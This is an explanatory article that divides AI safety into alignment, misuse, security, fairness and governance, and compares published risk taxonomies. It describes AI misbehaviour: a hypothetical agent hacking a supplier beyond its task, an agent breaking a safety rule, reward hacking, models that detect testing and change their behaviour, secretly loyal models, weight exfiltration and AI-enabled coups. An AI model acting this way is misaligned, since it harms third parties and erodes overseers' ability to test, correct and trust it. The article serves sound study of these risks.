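# The division of AI safety into alignment, misuse, fairness, governance and security

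## What are the five problems?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. One way to divide it is into five problems. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Security means protecting models, data and computer systems from adversaries. Fairness concerns how AI systems treat different groups of people and how societies share the wealth, power and risk that AI creates. Governance covers the laws, institutions, norms and agreements that determine how people build and use AI and who is accountable for the results.

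The term "AI safety" does not always cover all five problems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a wide usage and a narrow one. In the wide usage, the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from studies of biased algorithms to studies of AI-assisted terrorism. The narrow usage covers only catastrophes that future systems might cause. Its central worry is usually a highly capable system whose goals conflict with human ones, which makes safety nearly a synonym for alignment. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack, and notes that the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review backed by many governments, counts malicious use as a safety matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann,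 Galeev and colleagues, 2026) limits its agenda to technical work and leaves out policy research.

Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by companies and research institutes, many of them Chinese, sets no threshold of size or computing power for the term, so which models count as frontier changes as the technology advances. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little human involvement. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or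 a rule that two employees must approve a release.

### One model and three questions

Suppose a company trains a frontier model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, which are errors that let an outsider read, change or stop something its owner meant to protect. The company runs the model as an agent and sells its services to organisations that want to repair their flaws before anyone exploits them.

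The company is fictional, but AI models can find flaws in real software. Casper and colleagues report that new models have abruptly raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1000%.

A model like this can lead to harm in at least five ways. Three questions help to tell them apart: what causes the harm, who or what people must guard against, and who can prevent it. Lin and colleagues show why the second question matters with an example from communications engineering. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob repeats the computation and compares the results. An enemy who alters the message can also compute a new checksum to match, so Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold. The damage to the message may be the same in both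 cases, but a defence designed only for noise doesn't protect against an enemy.

| Problem | What causes the harm | Who or what to guard against | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers or users did not intend | The model | The developer, through training and testing; the operator, by limiting what the model can reach |
| Misuse | A person directs the model to do harm | The user | The developer and suppliers of computing power, by controlling access; likely victims, by repairing their defences; police and courts |
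| Security | Someone steals, alters or disables the model, its data or the systems around it | An outsider, an insider or the model itself | Whoever holds the asset, usually the developer and its cloud provider |
| Fairness | Errors fall more heavily on some groups, or gains reach only some | No adversary; the sources are data, design and price | The developer and its customers in part; governments for the wider distribution |
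| Governance | Nobody has the power or the duty to stop a dangerous decision | No single adversary; the sources are incentives and gaps in the rules | Legislatures, regulators and states acting together |

### Alignment

A hospital hires the agent to look for flaws in its billing system. Partway through, the agent breaks into a software supplier's servers because the files there would help it finish sooner. Nobody told it to attack the supplier.

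Whether this is a failure of alignment depends on the definition. The narrow definition most useful here comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano compared the AI to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer. Because the definition only requires trying, the assistant can misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still count as aligned. For example, an assistant who buys apples because they think the employer likes them is still aligned if the employer in fact prefers oranges. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job without making them more aligned.

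The definition therefore leaves out competence. If the agent took the supplier's servers for part of the hospital's own network, it was trying to do what the hospital wanted and got a fact wrong. If it had every indication that the hospital would object and broke in anyway, it was not trying to do what the hospital wanted. The supplier suffers the same intrusion either way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a strategy paper from Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction. It uses "misalignment" for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, in a very broad sense of "knowingly", and "mistake" for cases where the system does not realise that harm will follow. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. The paper argues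 that ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, helps a great deal against mistakes, while misalignment calls for defences designed with an adversary in mind.

Christiano's definition also leaves out whether the operator's wishes are good, so a model that faithfully helps a thief is aligned with the thief. He intended this, because he saw working out what is right as a separate problem from getting an AI to try to do it. His 2019 talk *AI alignment landscape* presents alignment of this kind as one part of "making AI go well". He also conceded that the definition is imprecise. It is unclear what it means for an AI system to have a motive, and the training objective is a poor guide, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but people want many other things.

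Many authors use "alignment" more broadly, to mean making an AI do both what its operator intends and what is good. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem into a technical part, how to build given values or principles into a system reliably, and a normative part, which values or principles to choose. Gabriel lists several things an AI might follow, including moral values and a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests.

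An AI system can follow an instruction without doing what the person who gave it intended. Developers trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, and it circled endlessly, collecting points, without ever finishing the race. Following a person's intentions can also cause problems, since the person may reason badly, lack information, or want help in harming someone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the further question of whether developers should consider only the user's wishes and well-being or those of other people too.

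A model that obediently helps a criminal is aligned with the criminal on Christiano's definition, but not aligned at all on the wider usage. Two researchers can therefore agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether it was aligned.

The developer is best placed to prevent misalignment, but only if it can detect the problem. Casper and colleagues describe models that recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for developers, found so much of this awareness in one version of Anthropic's model Claude that it concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. The operator has the cruder option of restricting what the agent can access. If the hospital had confined the agent to the billing system, the agent's alignment would have mattered less to the supplier.

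### Misuse and security

A criminal now opens an account with the company and poses as a security consultant. The criminal tells the agent to find a way into a city's payment system, and the agent complies.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that "harmful" is contested and consider only cases that large parts of society would recognise as harm. As an example of misuse, Casper and colleagues cite attackers who used one of Anthropic's models for a largely automated set of cyber attacks in 2025.

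Anderljung and Hazell break misuse into steps, and different people can intervene at each. The criminal first needs the model and things unrelated to AI, such as a way to collect the stolen money. At this point the developer can train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, or check who its customers are, and a cloud company can decline to rent out computers. Next, the attack has to reach the city, which can find and repair the flaw first, perhaps with the same agent. Afterwards the police can pursue the criminal, with a better chance of success if the developer kept records that connect the attack to an account.

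The developer cannot simply delete the agent's dangerous skill, because the city uses it too. A list of unrepaired flaws is as useful to the defender as to the attacker, and the company sells such lists.

Suppose the company catches the criminal and closes the account, but someone then breaks into its network and copies the model's weights. This is a failure of security. Lin and colleagues analyse security in terms of an asset, an adversary who wants it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary reach it. Here the asset is the weights, the adversary is the thief, and the vulnerability might be a careless employee's password. The criminal in the misuse case was a customer who harmed the city, whereas the thief harms the company first and probably others later.

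Stealing a model's weights undoes much of the company's work against misuse. Account checks and monitoring work only while the model runs on the company's machines, and a thief with the weights can run it elsewhere and strip out its safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell recall that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator people could run themselves, could turn off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Shah and colleagues therefore want developers to limit how many people can access the weights without someone else's approval.

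Authors draw the line between misuse and security differently. If the criminal had used a cleverly worded request to trick the agent into ignoring its rules, Lin and colleagues would also count that as a security problem, because someone deliberately exploited a weakness in the system.

### Fairness and governance

In the next case, the agent stays within its instructions, every customer is honest, and the weights are secure. The service costs several million dollars a year. Large banks buy it and repair their systems. Small hospitals, town councils and firms in poorer countries cannot afford it, and criminals with weaker tools target them because the banks have become too difficult to attack. Selling the service has moved the danger onto people who had no say in it, even though neither the seller nor the buyers broke a rule or gave a harmful order.

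This is unfairness in distribution. An example of unfairness in treatment would be the model overlooking flaws more often in software written for speakers of smaller languages. Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw on a list of AI harms that includes both kinds: systems that behave worse towards some social groups than others, and automation that deepens existing economic inequality. A developer can measure and correct its model's errors, and it can offer a hospital a lower price. It has much less influence over how an entire economy divides the gains from AI, which depends on governments, employers and markets.

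The last case begins earlier than the others, when the company has finished the model but not yet released it. Some employees think it is dangerous, and a competitor is a few weeks from releasing a similar one. No authority can require the company to test the model. The company could test it voluntarily, but it would lose customers during the delay, and the public would be exposed to the competitor's model instead.

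*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022) uses "governance" for the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, together with the policy and research efforts to make this go well. Earlier slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), distinguish a descriptive sense of the word, which covers whatever processes make and carry out decisions, from a normative sense, which covers only good sets of such processes, usually meaning that they are effective, legitimate, inclusive and able to adapt. The fictional company has governance in the descriptive sense, since it has a board, contracts and laws to obey, but it lacks a process that would be effective against this particular danger.

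Shah and colleagues use the term "structural risks" for harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented. They exclude these risks from their technical programme because the remedies often require new norms or institutions.

Such institutions partly exist. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, compliance checks and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for controlling how companies deploy AI systems. Published arrangements are an imperfect measure, since a country may have a rule and not enforce it, or act without one. Casper and colleagues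 argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

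## How else can AI risks be divided, and do the categories hold?

The division into five problems sorts AI risks mainly by what causes the harm and who can prevent it. Other researchers sort them by the stage of design at which something goes wrong, by whether anyone intends harm, by the kind of damage, or by the remedy. Each method groups some dangers together and leaves others out.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

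An influential early scheme, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), covers only accidents. The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorts accidents by where in the design process things went wrong, and illustrates each kind with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

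Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly may cause a negative side effect, such as knocking over a vase in its way, because the objective gives no weight to vases. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its camera, which is reward hacking because the robot scores well without cleaning. In other cases the designer knows the right objective but cannot check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to answer a question about every object. Even when the objective is right, the learning process may be at fault. The robot may experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or carry habits from an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

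These groupings help engineers find general solutions. A painting robot should avoid knocking over furniture just as a cleaning robot should, so a method that works for one might work for the other. Amodei and colleagues deliberately kept the scheme narrow. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy but treated it as separate from their subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also looks for the cause of an accident in the technical design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) applies three of the original paper's problems to real cases to find what such frameworks miss.

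By 2019 many analysts divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both terms direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the system that misbehaved or the person who misused it. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which examines how a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives, and how those incentives affect the technology in turn. Their example is the European railways before the First World War, which worked as intended and were not misused. On one prominent but contested account, the railways' interlocking timetables still helped cause and widen the war, because they forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

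The perspectives lead to different interventions. Someone concerned with misuse tries to change a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and someone concerned with accidents tries to make an engineer more careful or competent. Someone who takes the structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one person or organisation behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

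AI could change structure in this sense by weakening nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI made submarines and mobile missile launchers much easier to find, a state might fear losing its own and attack first in a crisis, even though no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

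Structure can also change how people build AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the pressures on them also had to change, usually through regulation and legal liability. Such pressures are harder to change between states, because no authority stands above them.

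Some writers came to treat "structural risk" as a third category beside accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is primarily a perspective that also applies to accidents and misuse. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and also had structural causes. On this view, asking what share of AI risk is structural makes no sense, but one can ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk.

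The term can still refer more narrowly to harms for which no single actor is clearly at fault. One example in the post is a gradual loss of control, in which competent, well-meaning organisations hand more and more decisions to AI systems because they could not otherwise keep up with rivals.

### Sources of danger and kinds of harm

Later schemes cover a wider range of risks. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided catastrophic AI risks by source: people with bad intentions (malicious use), competition (AI races), carelessness inside organisations (organisational failures) and the AI system itself (rogue AI). The *International AI Safety Report* uses three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions can happen without any ill will, and systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across a society, even if no single system is faulty.

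Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, set out to collect the competing lists in one database. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes an early version with 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. In December 2025, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more frameworks and about 200 new categories. The March 2026 edition of the main paper counts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The entries come from overlapping documents, so the same danger can appear many times. The same word can also stand for different dangers. "Privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data or to a government spying on its citizens.

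Slattery and colleagues classify the entries in two ways. Their causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each entry gets exactly one answer to each question. Their domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. A risk may belong to several domains.

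Many risks don't fit a two-way split by cause, intent or timing. Of the entries that the team could code, the source documents attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans. Another 21% had an unclear cause or arose from the interaction of people and AI. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%, and about 30% fit neither category. For timing, 13% fell before deployment and 62% after it, and a quarter spanned both or gave no time. These figures count the risks that the documents describe, and the repository does not record how likely or severe those risks are. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether people outside their team would sort new risks in the same way.

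The domain taxonomy shows which risks frameworks leave out. They covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range of one to 20. Only 7% of frameworks mentioned risks from interactions among AI systems, and 3% mentioned the welfare of AI systems.

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for India, counts something as an AI safety risk if developers could conceivably reduce it by deploying a new version of the AI. Caste bias qualifies, and Aggarwal and colleagues note that Western taxonomies omit it. Malicious deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, also qualify because better guardrails could block them. Job losses and digital addiction do not, since no new version would solve them on its own, and neither does the deliberate use of an autonomous weapon that performs as designed. A layperson can apply this test, but it treats the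 missing guardrail as the root cause of a deepfake, even though the person who made the fake also caused the harm and could have prevented it.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

In the Google DeepMind strategy, Shah and colleagues also wanted to group risks that similar measures could address, so they sorted risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, rather than by subject area. A cyber attack ordered by a criminal, for example, needs a different kind of defence from one that an AI system undertakes against its developer's wishes.

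| Area | Who intends or knows of the harm | What makes it difficult | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intends it, against the developer's wishes | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system knows that it is causing harm the developer did not intend | The AI system is an adversary | An assistant gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
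| Mistakes | Nobody | The world is complex | An AI system misses a joke and recommends glue to hold cheese on a pizza |
| Structural risks | Nobody, and no single actor is at fault | Incentives, culture and similar forces | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

The word "knows" is meant broadly here. Shah and colleagues call a harmful output misaligned if its cause lies in the AI system or its training and the designers would not endorse that cause. The system need not be able to state the cause. A lending system that rejects minority applicants more often is therefore misaligned if some part of it changes the evaluation according to the applicant's group, even though it has no plan to harm anyone. If the harm is caused by facts that the system never received, it is a mistake. In their example, an AI system tells a joke about death to a user without knowing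 that the user is at a funeral.

Developers can therefore, in principle, find misalignment by examining the model alone, but to judge the other three areas they must also know how and where people use it. Mistakes and structural risks differ in timescale. A mistake comes from a short sequence of outputs, while a structural harm develops slowly enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it.

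The strategy then sets aside mistakes and structural risks, for different reasons. Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes because they think them unlikely to cause severe harm, meaning harm large enough to damage humanity significantly. Ordinary safety engineering has made such harm from human error extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work as well for AI. Where adversaries are a danger, defences against deliberate attacks should also stop errors. Better systems also make fewer mistakes, and many people already work on improving them. For the remaining cases, developers can keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, pass its actions through a separate safety check, or introduce it in stages.

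Shah and colleagues allow two exceptions. An AI system doing scientific research might invent something dangerous without realising it, and armed forces might deploy an unreliable system because they fear falling behind. The military exception weakens the case for treating mistakes as a separate category, because it results from competition, which is a structural force. The argument that engineers will take ordinary precautions holds only if they are given enough time to take them.

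Shah and colleagues call structural risks serious but exclude them from their strategy because each may need its own approach, and people may have to settle politically what would count as a solution. A developer cannot do this alone. Technical work can still help. If developers learn to train a model towards any chosen target, regulators can require models to follow rules that are hard to state precisely. The exclusion reflects the limits of one company's technical programme and doesn't imply that structural risks are unlikely or less dangerous.

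Shah and colleagues say their areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They expect that combining the safeguards for both areas will usually work well, though some combinations of risks may need their own measures. The definitions also exclude a developer that deliberately turns its own obedient model against the public, because they treat both misuse and misalignment as departures from the developer's intent.

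### Where the schemes and the five problems part

Set against the five problems, the schemes agree most closely on misuse and differ most over security and fairness.

| Scheme | Alignment | Misuse | Security | Fairness | Governance | In the scheme but outside the five problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Side effects, reward hacking, costly oversight | No heading | No heading | No heading | No heading | Unsafe experiments and errors in unfamiliar settings |
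| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accidents | Misuse | No heading | Accidents (biased algorithms); structure (monopolies, lost jobs) | Structure | Accidents from lack of skill |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AI | Malicious use | No heading | No heading | AI races, organisational failures | Accidents through carelessness |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Malfunctions | Malicious use | No heading | Systemic risks, in part | Systemic risks, in part | Malfunctions from simple unreliability |
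| Slattery and colleagues (domains) | AI pursuing its own goals | Malicious actors | Attacks on AI systems | Discrimination, unequal performance, inequality, concentrated power | Competition, governance failure | Honest misinformation, overreliance, environmental harm, AI welfare |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | Misuse | No heading; a defence against misuse and misalignment | Misalignment (bias); structural risks (inequality) | Structural risks | Mistakes |

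Security often has no category of its own because most of these schemes sort harms by their origin. The theft of a model's weights matters mainly for what the thief does next, so it is easy to treat security as a way of preventing misuse. Fairness is split across categories because a biased decision can come from a flaw in one model, while inequality comes from a whole economy.

The last column shows that the five problems are not a complete list either. Suppose a well-meaning doctor relies on an aligned medical system that makes an error, and a patient dies. Nobody misused the system or broke into it, and the error may be no more common in one group than in another. If the death counts as a governance problem because a regulator might have demanded better testing, then so does almost any other harm, since a regulator could demand something about that too.

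### A known fault and a race

A hypothetical case is harder to fit into the categories. A company sells an agent that schedules lift maintenance in blocks of flats. The owners give the agent a budget, and its instructions forbid running any lift more than six months after its last brake inspection. In testing, engineers discover that the agent sometimes postpones an inspection and keeps the lift running when money is short. They need two months to fix this, but a rival will release a similar product in three weeks, so the managers release the agent with the fault. It postpones an inspection to save money, a brake fails, and several people are hurt.

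The injury looks like the kind of accident Amodei and colleagues describe, because training gave too much weight to cost and too little to brakes. But their definition requires the result to be unexpected, and the engineers had seen this behaviour before. Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment, since the agent had the rule and broke it. Anyone using the causal taxonomy of Slattery and colleagues would have to attribute the injury to either the agent's decision or the managers', or else put the case under "other".

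Whether the harm is structural depends on whether we ask about these particular injuries or about the level of risk. Shah and colleagues exclude any harm that one actor could have prevented simply by behaving differently. By that test the harm is not structural, because the company's agent would not have injured these people if the company had waited. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask about the level of risk. The company's restraint would have done little to lower it if the rival's agent has the same fault and the owners would have bought that one instead.

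The AI researcher David Krueger objects to sorting such cases into accidents and misuse. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risk, or "x-risk", the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, but its argument also applies to the lifts. Neither word fits the injury, because "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen it and "misuse" suggests that someone wanted people to get hurt. The managers foresaw the injury, but their aim was sales. Krueger thinks that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit. He expects negligent and reckless deployment of any technology whose harms fall heavily on others, unless it is regulated. He later added that he mainly objected to treating the two words as the only options.

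The law has words for the space between them. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five degrees of responsibility:

- intent, where someone seeks the harm
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect
- recklessness, where someone knows that the harm may happen
- negligence, where someone should have known
- accident, where nobody could have been expected to know

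The lift company was reckless. If it had skipped the tests and never found the fault, it would have been negligent. Dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves out the middle of this scale, where Krueger expects the danger to lie.

Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind strategy, replied that people do blame a company for accidents with a product it has released. They call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the word that seemed to excuse everyone, because it suggests that the problem lay in the structure and that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

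Krueger called this a good point and accepted that there was a rhetorical case against the structural framing, but he still thought it often described reality better. He worried that the alternative framing would lead people to conclude that developers merely need to be more careful, and to overlook developers' incentives to be less careful.

Part of this dispute is about what the word "accident" implies, and people use it both ways. Olivier Coutu commented on Krueger's post that the word is falling out of favour in road safety because he understood it to suggest that nobody should be blamed. Steven Byrnes replied that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Coutu said he would have preferred "incident" there. Changing the word may not help much, however. Rob Bensinger doubted that a warning about "recklessness"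 would reach AI researchers, because they would notice that they do not feel reckless and decide that it was about someone else.

The two positions are compatible on the other part of the dispute, which is what to change. A court can hold the lift company liable for this injury while a regulator requires every seller to correct known faults before release. Liability also changes the incentives, since the next company in the race will expect to pay for the harm it causes. Krueger goes further and says that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, though he offers this as a judgement rather than a measurement. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns against claims of this kind unless the person making them first defines a category with boundaries.

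### Do the categories have to be exclusive?

Categories need to be mutually exclusive if they are used for counting. If one incident can appear under three headings, the shares will add up to more than 100%, and a funder who compares the headings will count some harm more than once. Any ranking of categories by importance has the same problem. Slattery and colleagues avoid double counting in their causal taxonomy, but this leaves large groups labelled "other", which contain many of the cases where people and AI systems cause harm together.

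Overlap between the categories does little harm when people choose safeguards, because they don't have to decide whether the injury was misalignment or structural before acting. The lift company's engineers should retrain the agent to keep to the rule, and the building owners should have a separate control that stops any lift whose inspection is overdue. Neither measure removes the pressure to release early, so regulation or liability is also needed.

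Some distinctions are therefore worth keeping even though they overlap. One participant in the discussion under Krueger's post compared AI with guns. Better safety procedures can prevent a death on a film set from a real gun mistaken for a prop, laws and security can prevent a school shooting, and diplomacy can prevent a war. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike guns, and that he could not recall seeing "accident versus misuse" used helpfully in writing. Byrnes defended a related distinction, between an AI system that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does something they never wanted. He found that newcomers tend to assume any warning of an AI catastrophe must be about villains. But he agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse do not cover every case. For example, neither word fits if two countries at war each order an AI system to win and everyone dies in the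 crossfire.

Overlapping categories do harm when people treat them as exclusive and stop at the first one that fits. After the Uber crash, commentators blamed a technical failure in the vision system, and only later investigations found that the brake had been disabled and identified the pressures that led to it.

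## Why would solving alignment leave other problems open?

Researchers who treat AI safety as several problems don't need clean borders between the categories. They only need to show that developers could solve alignment and AI could still lead to disaster. The argument has four premises:

1. The problems have different causes.
2. They yield to different methods.
3. They depend on different people and institutions.
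4. Success in one does not bring success in the others.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise. The other three are evidence for that premise but can't prove it, because two diseases with different causes may still respond to the same drug.

The premise that these problems have different causes is only partly true, because competition contributes to several of them. A company in a race may release a model with a known fault, neglect the security of its weights and sell to customers it hasn't checked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a danger with a more distinctive cause, the gradual loss of control as people build AI into more of society. The paper concludes that much of the work of managing this danger would have to happen downstream, by shaping how societies adopt AI and protecting people's ability to meet their basic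 needs.

The technical problems have more methods and people in common with each other than with the social problems. A record of everything an agent did can help expose a misaligned agent, a criminal customer or a dishonest employee, but model training has no equivalent of taxes, treaties or elections. A developer can work on all the technical problems, but it can't impose rules on a foreign competitor.

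The fourth premise could mean that solving alignment doesn't guarantee that the other problems go away, or, more strongly, that it doesn't even help with them. The stronger claim is false. An agent that reliably does what its operator wants will not try to steal its own weights, so security staff have one fewer adversary. The case for treating the problems as separate depends only on the weaker claim, and one plausible way for aligned AI to lead to disaster is enough to establish it.

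### Alignment in Christiano's tree

In a 2019 talk, Christiano divided the requirements for "making AI go well" into three main branches: alignment in his narrow sense, competence, and coping with the impacts of AI. His definition of alignment does not include competence. The impacts, such as shifts in political power or new destructive technologies, can cause trouble even if the systems are aligned and competent.

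Christiano then divided the alignment branch using the idea of an "alignment tax", which is whatever a developer gives up by insisting on an aligned system, such as money, time or performance. If the tax were zero, developers would have no reason to build an unaligned system. If alignment were impossible no matter how much developers gave up, the only safe choice would be not to build the system. Technical research can lower the tax, and people can also become more willing to accept it, for example through an agreement among competitors.

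To lower the alignment tax, researchers can develop kinds of AI that are easier to align or find ways to align the kinds that developers already use. For systems that learn, Christiano further divided this work into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means finding a training objective that rewards what people want. Inner alignment means ensuring that the trained system pursues that objective, including in situations unlike those in its training.

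Much of what people call alignment research therefore covers only a few small branches of Christiano's tree. A method could solve both outer and inner alignment and still protect nobody if it doubled the cost of a model and every company declined to use it. Whether companies will pay depends partly on governance, so the tree puts some governance inside alignment. Misuse, security and fairness have no main branches of their own and fall largely under coping with impacts, which Christiano mostly set aside to discuss alignment.

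Even if researchers solved the technical problems, every developer accepted the alignment tax, and AI systems were competent as well as aligned, at least three proposed routes to disaster might remain open.

### A small group seizes power

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse or warn others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work.

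Solving alignment would still leave open the problem of an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, such as a head of state or a company's chief executive. A soldier ordered to fire on a parliament may disobey, but an AI system aligned with its commander, in Christiano's sense, would carry out the order.

Secret loyalty is another problem that solving alignment would leave open. Someone at a developer could train a model to serve that person while it appears to serve its buyers. The model would be aligned with that person but not with the buyers. If it later helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and armed forces might eventually rely on systems that secretly serve someone else.

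The last is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might have the only AI systems with superhuman skill in cyber attacks, weapons design, strategy or persuasion, and could use them before anyone else had a defence.

Alignment research would help against secret loyalties, because a test that finds goals a model acquired by accident might also find goals that someone planted deliberately. But someone independent of the plotters has to run it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such audits, along with sharing powerful capabilities among several parties and rules against using AI for coups. These measures restrain the people in charge of the AI as much as the AI itself.

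A developer could also train its models to refuse to help with a coup, but it would first have to decide whom a model should obey and when. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an AI system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. If the President gives an order that might violate the Constitution, the system needs a rule for how confident it must be of a violation before it refuses. Alignment techniques could build in such a rule once somebody has chosen one. Under the wider usage of "alignment", a model that assists a coup is not aligned. Solving alignment would then rule out such assistance by definition, but deciding whom a model should obey would be part of the alignment problem.

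No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the scenario assumes AI that can replace a large share of the people a government depends on. If rulers still need thousands of human soldiers, those soldiers can refuse to take part.

### People lose influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a disaster that could happen without a plot or an AI system with hidden aims. It argues that the economy, states and culture serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of gross domestic product for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

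AI that does most work better and more cheaply would weaken both kinds of influence. A firm that insists on human decisions would be less competitive than one that lets AI decide. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend, so firms would have less reason to make what people want. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their populations. An automated police force would also have no officers who might refuse an order.

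The three systems could make each other worse. Companies that grew rich from AI could lobby against laws that protect human workers, and advertise to make replacing those workers more acceptable. Some remedies would only move the problem from one system to another. A state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

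Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably while their influence over the economy and the state shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get enough land, energy or food, because AI systems outcompete them for scarce resources. The researchers think this second outcome could plausibly end in human extinction.

All this could happen even if every AI system followed the goals its operator gave it. For example, one system might select good investments, another might draft laws as ministers request, and a third might keep a lonely person company. None of them would have the job of preserving human influence over society as a whole.

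One might object that obedient AI systems would leave their owners in power, so the result would be rule by a few people rather than the disempowerment of everyone. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners would also be under pressure to hand over decisions, and that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely. This reply is more convincing for firms in a competitive market than for a ruler with no serious rivals, who could overrule the AI systems without falling behind.

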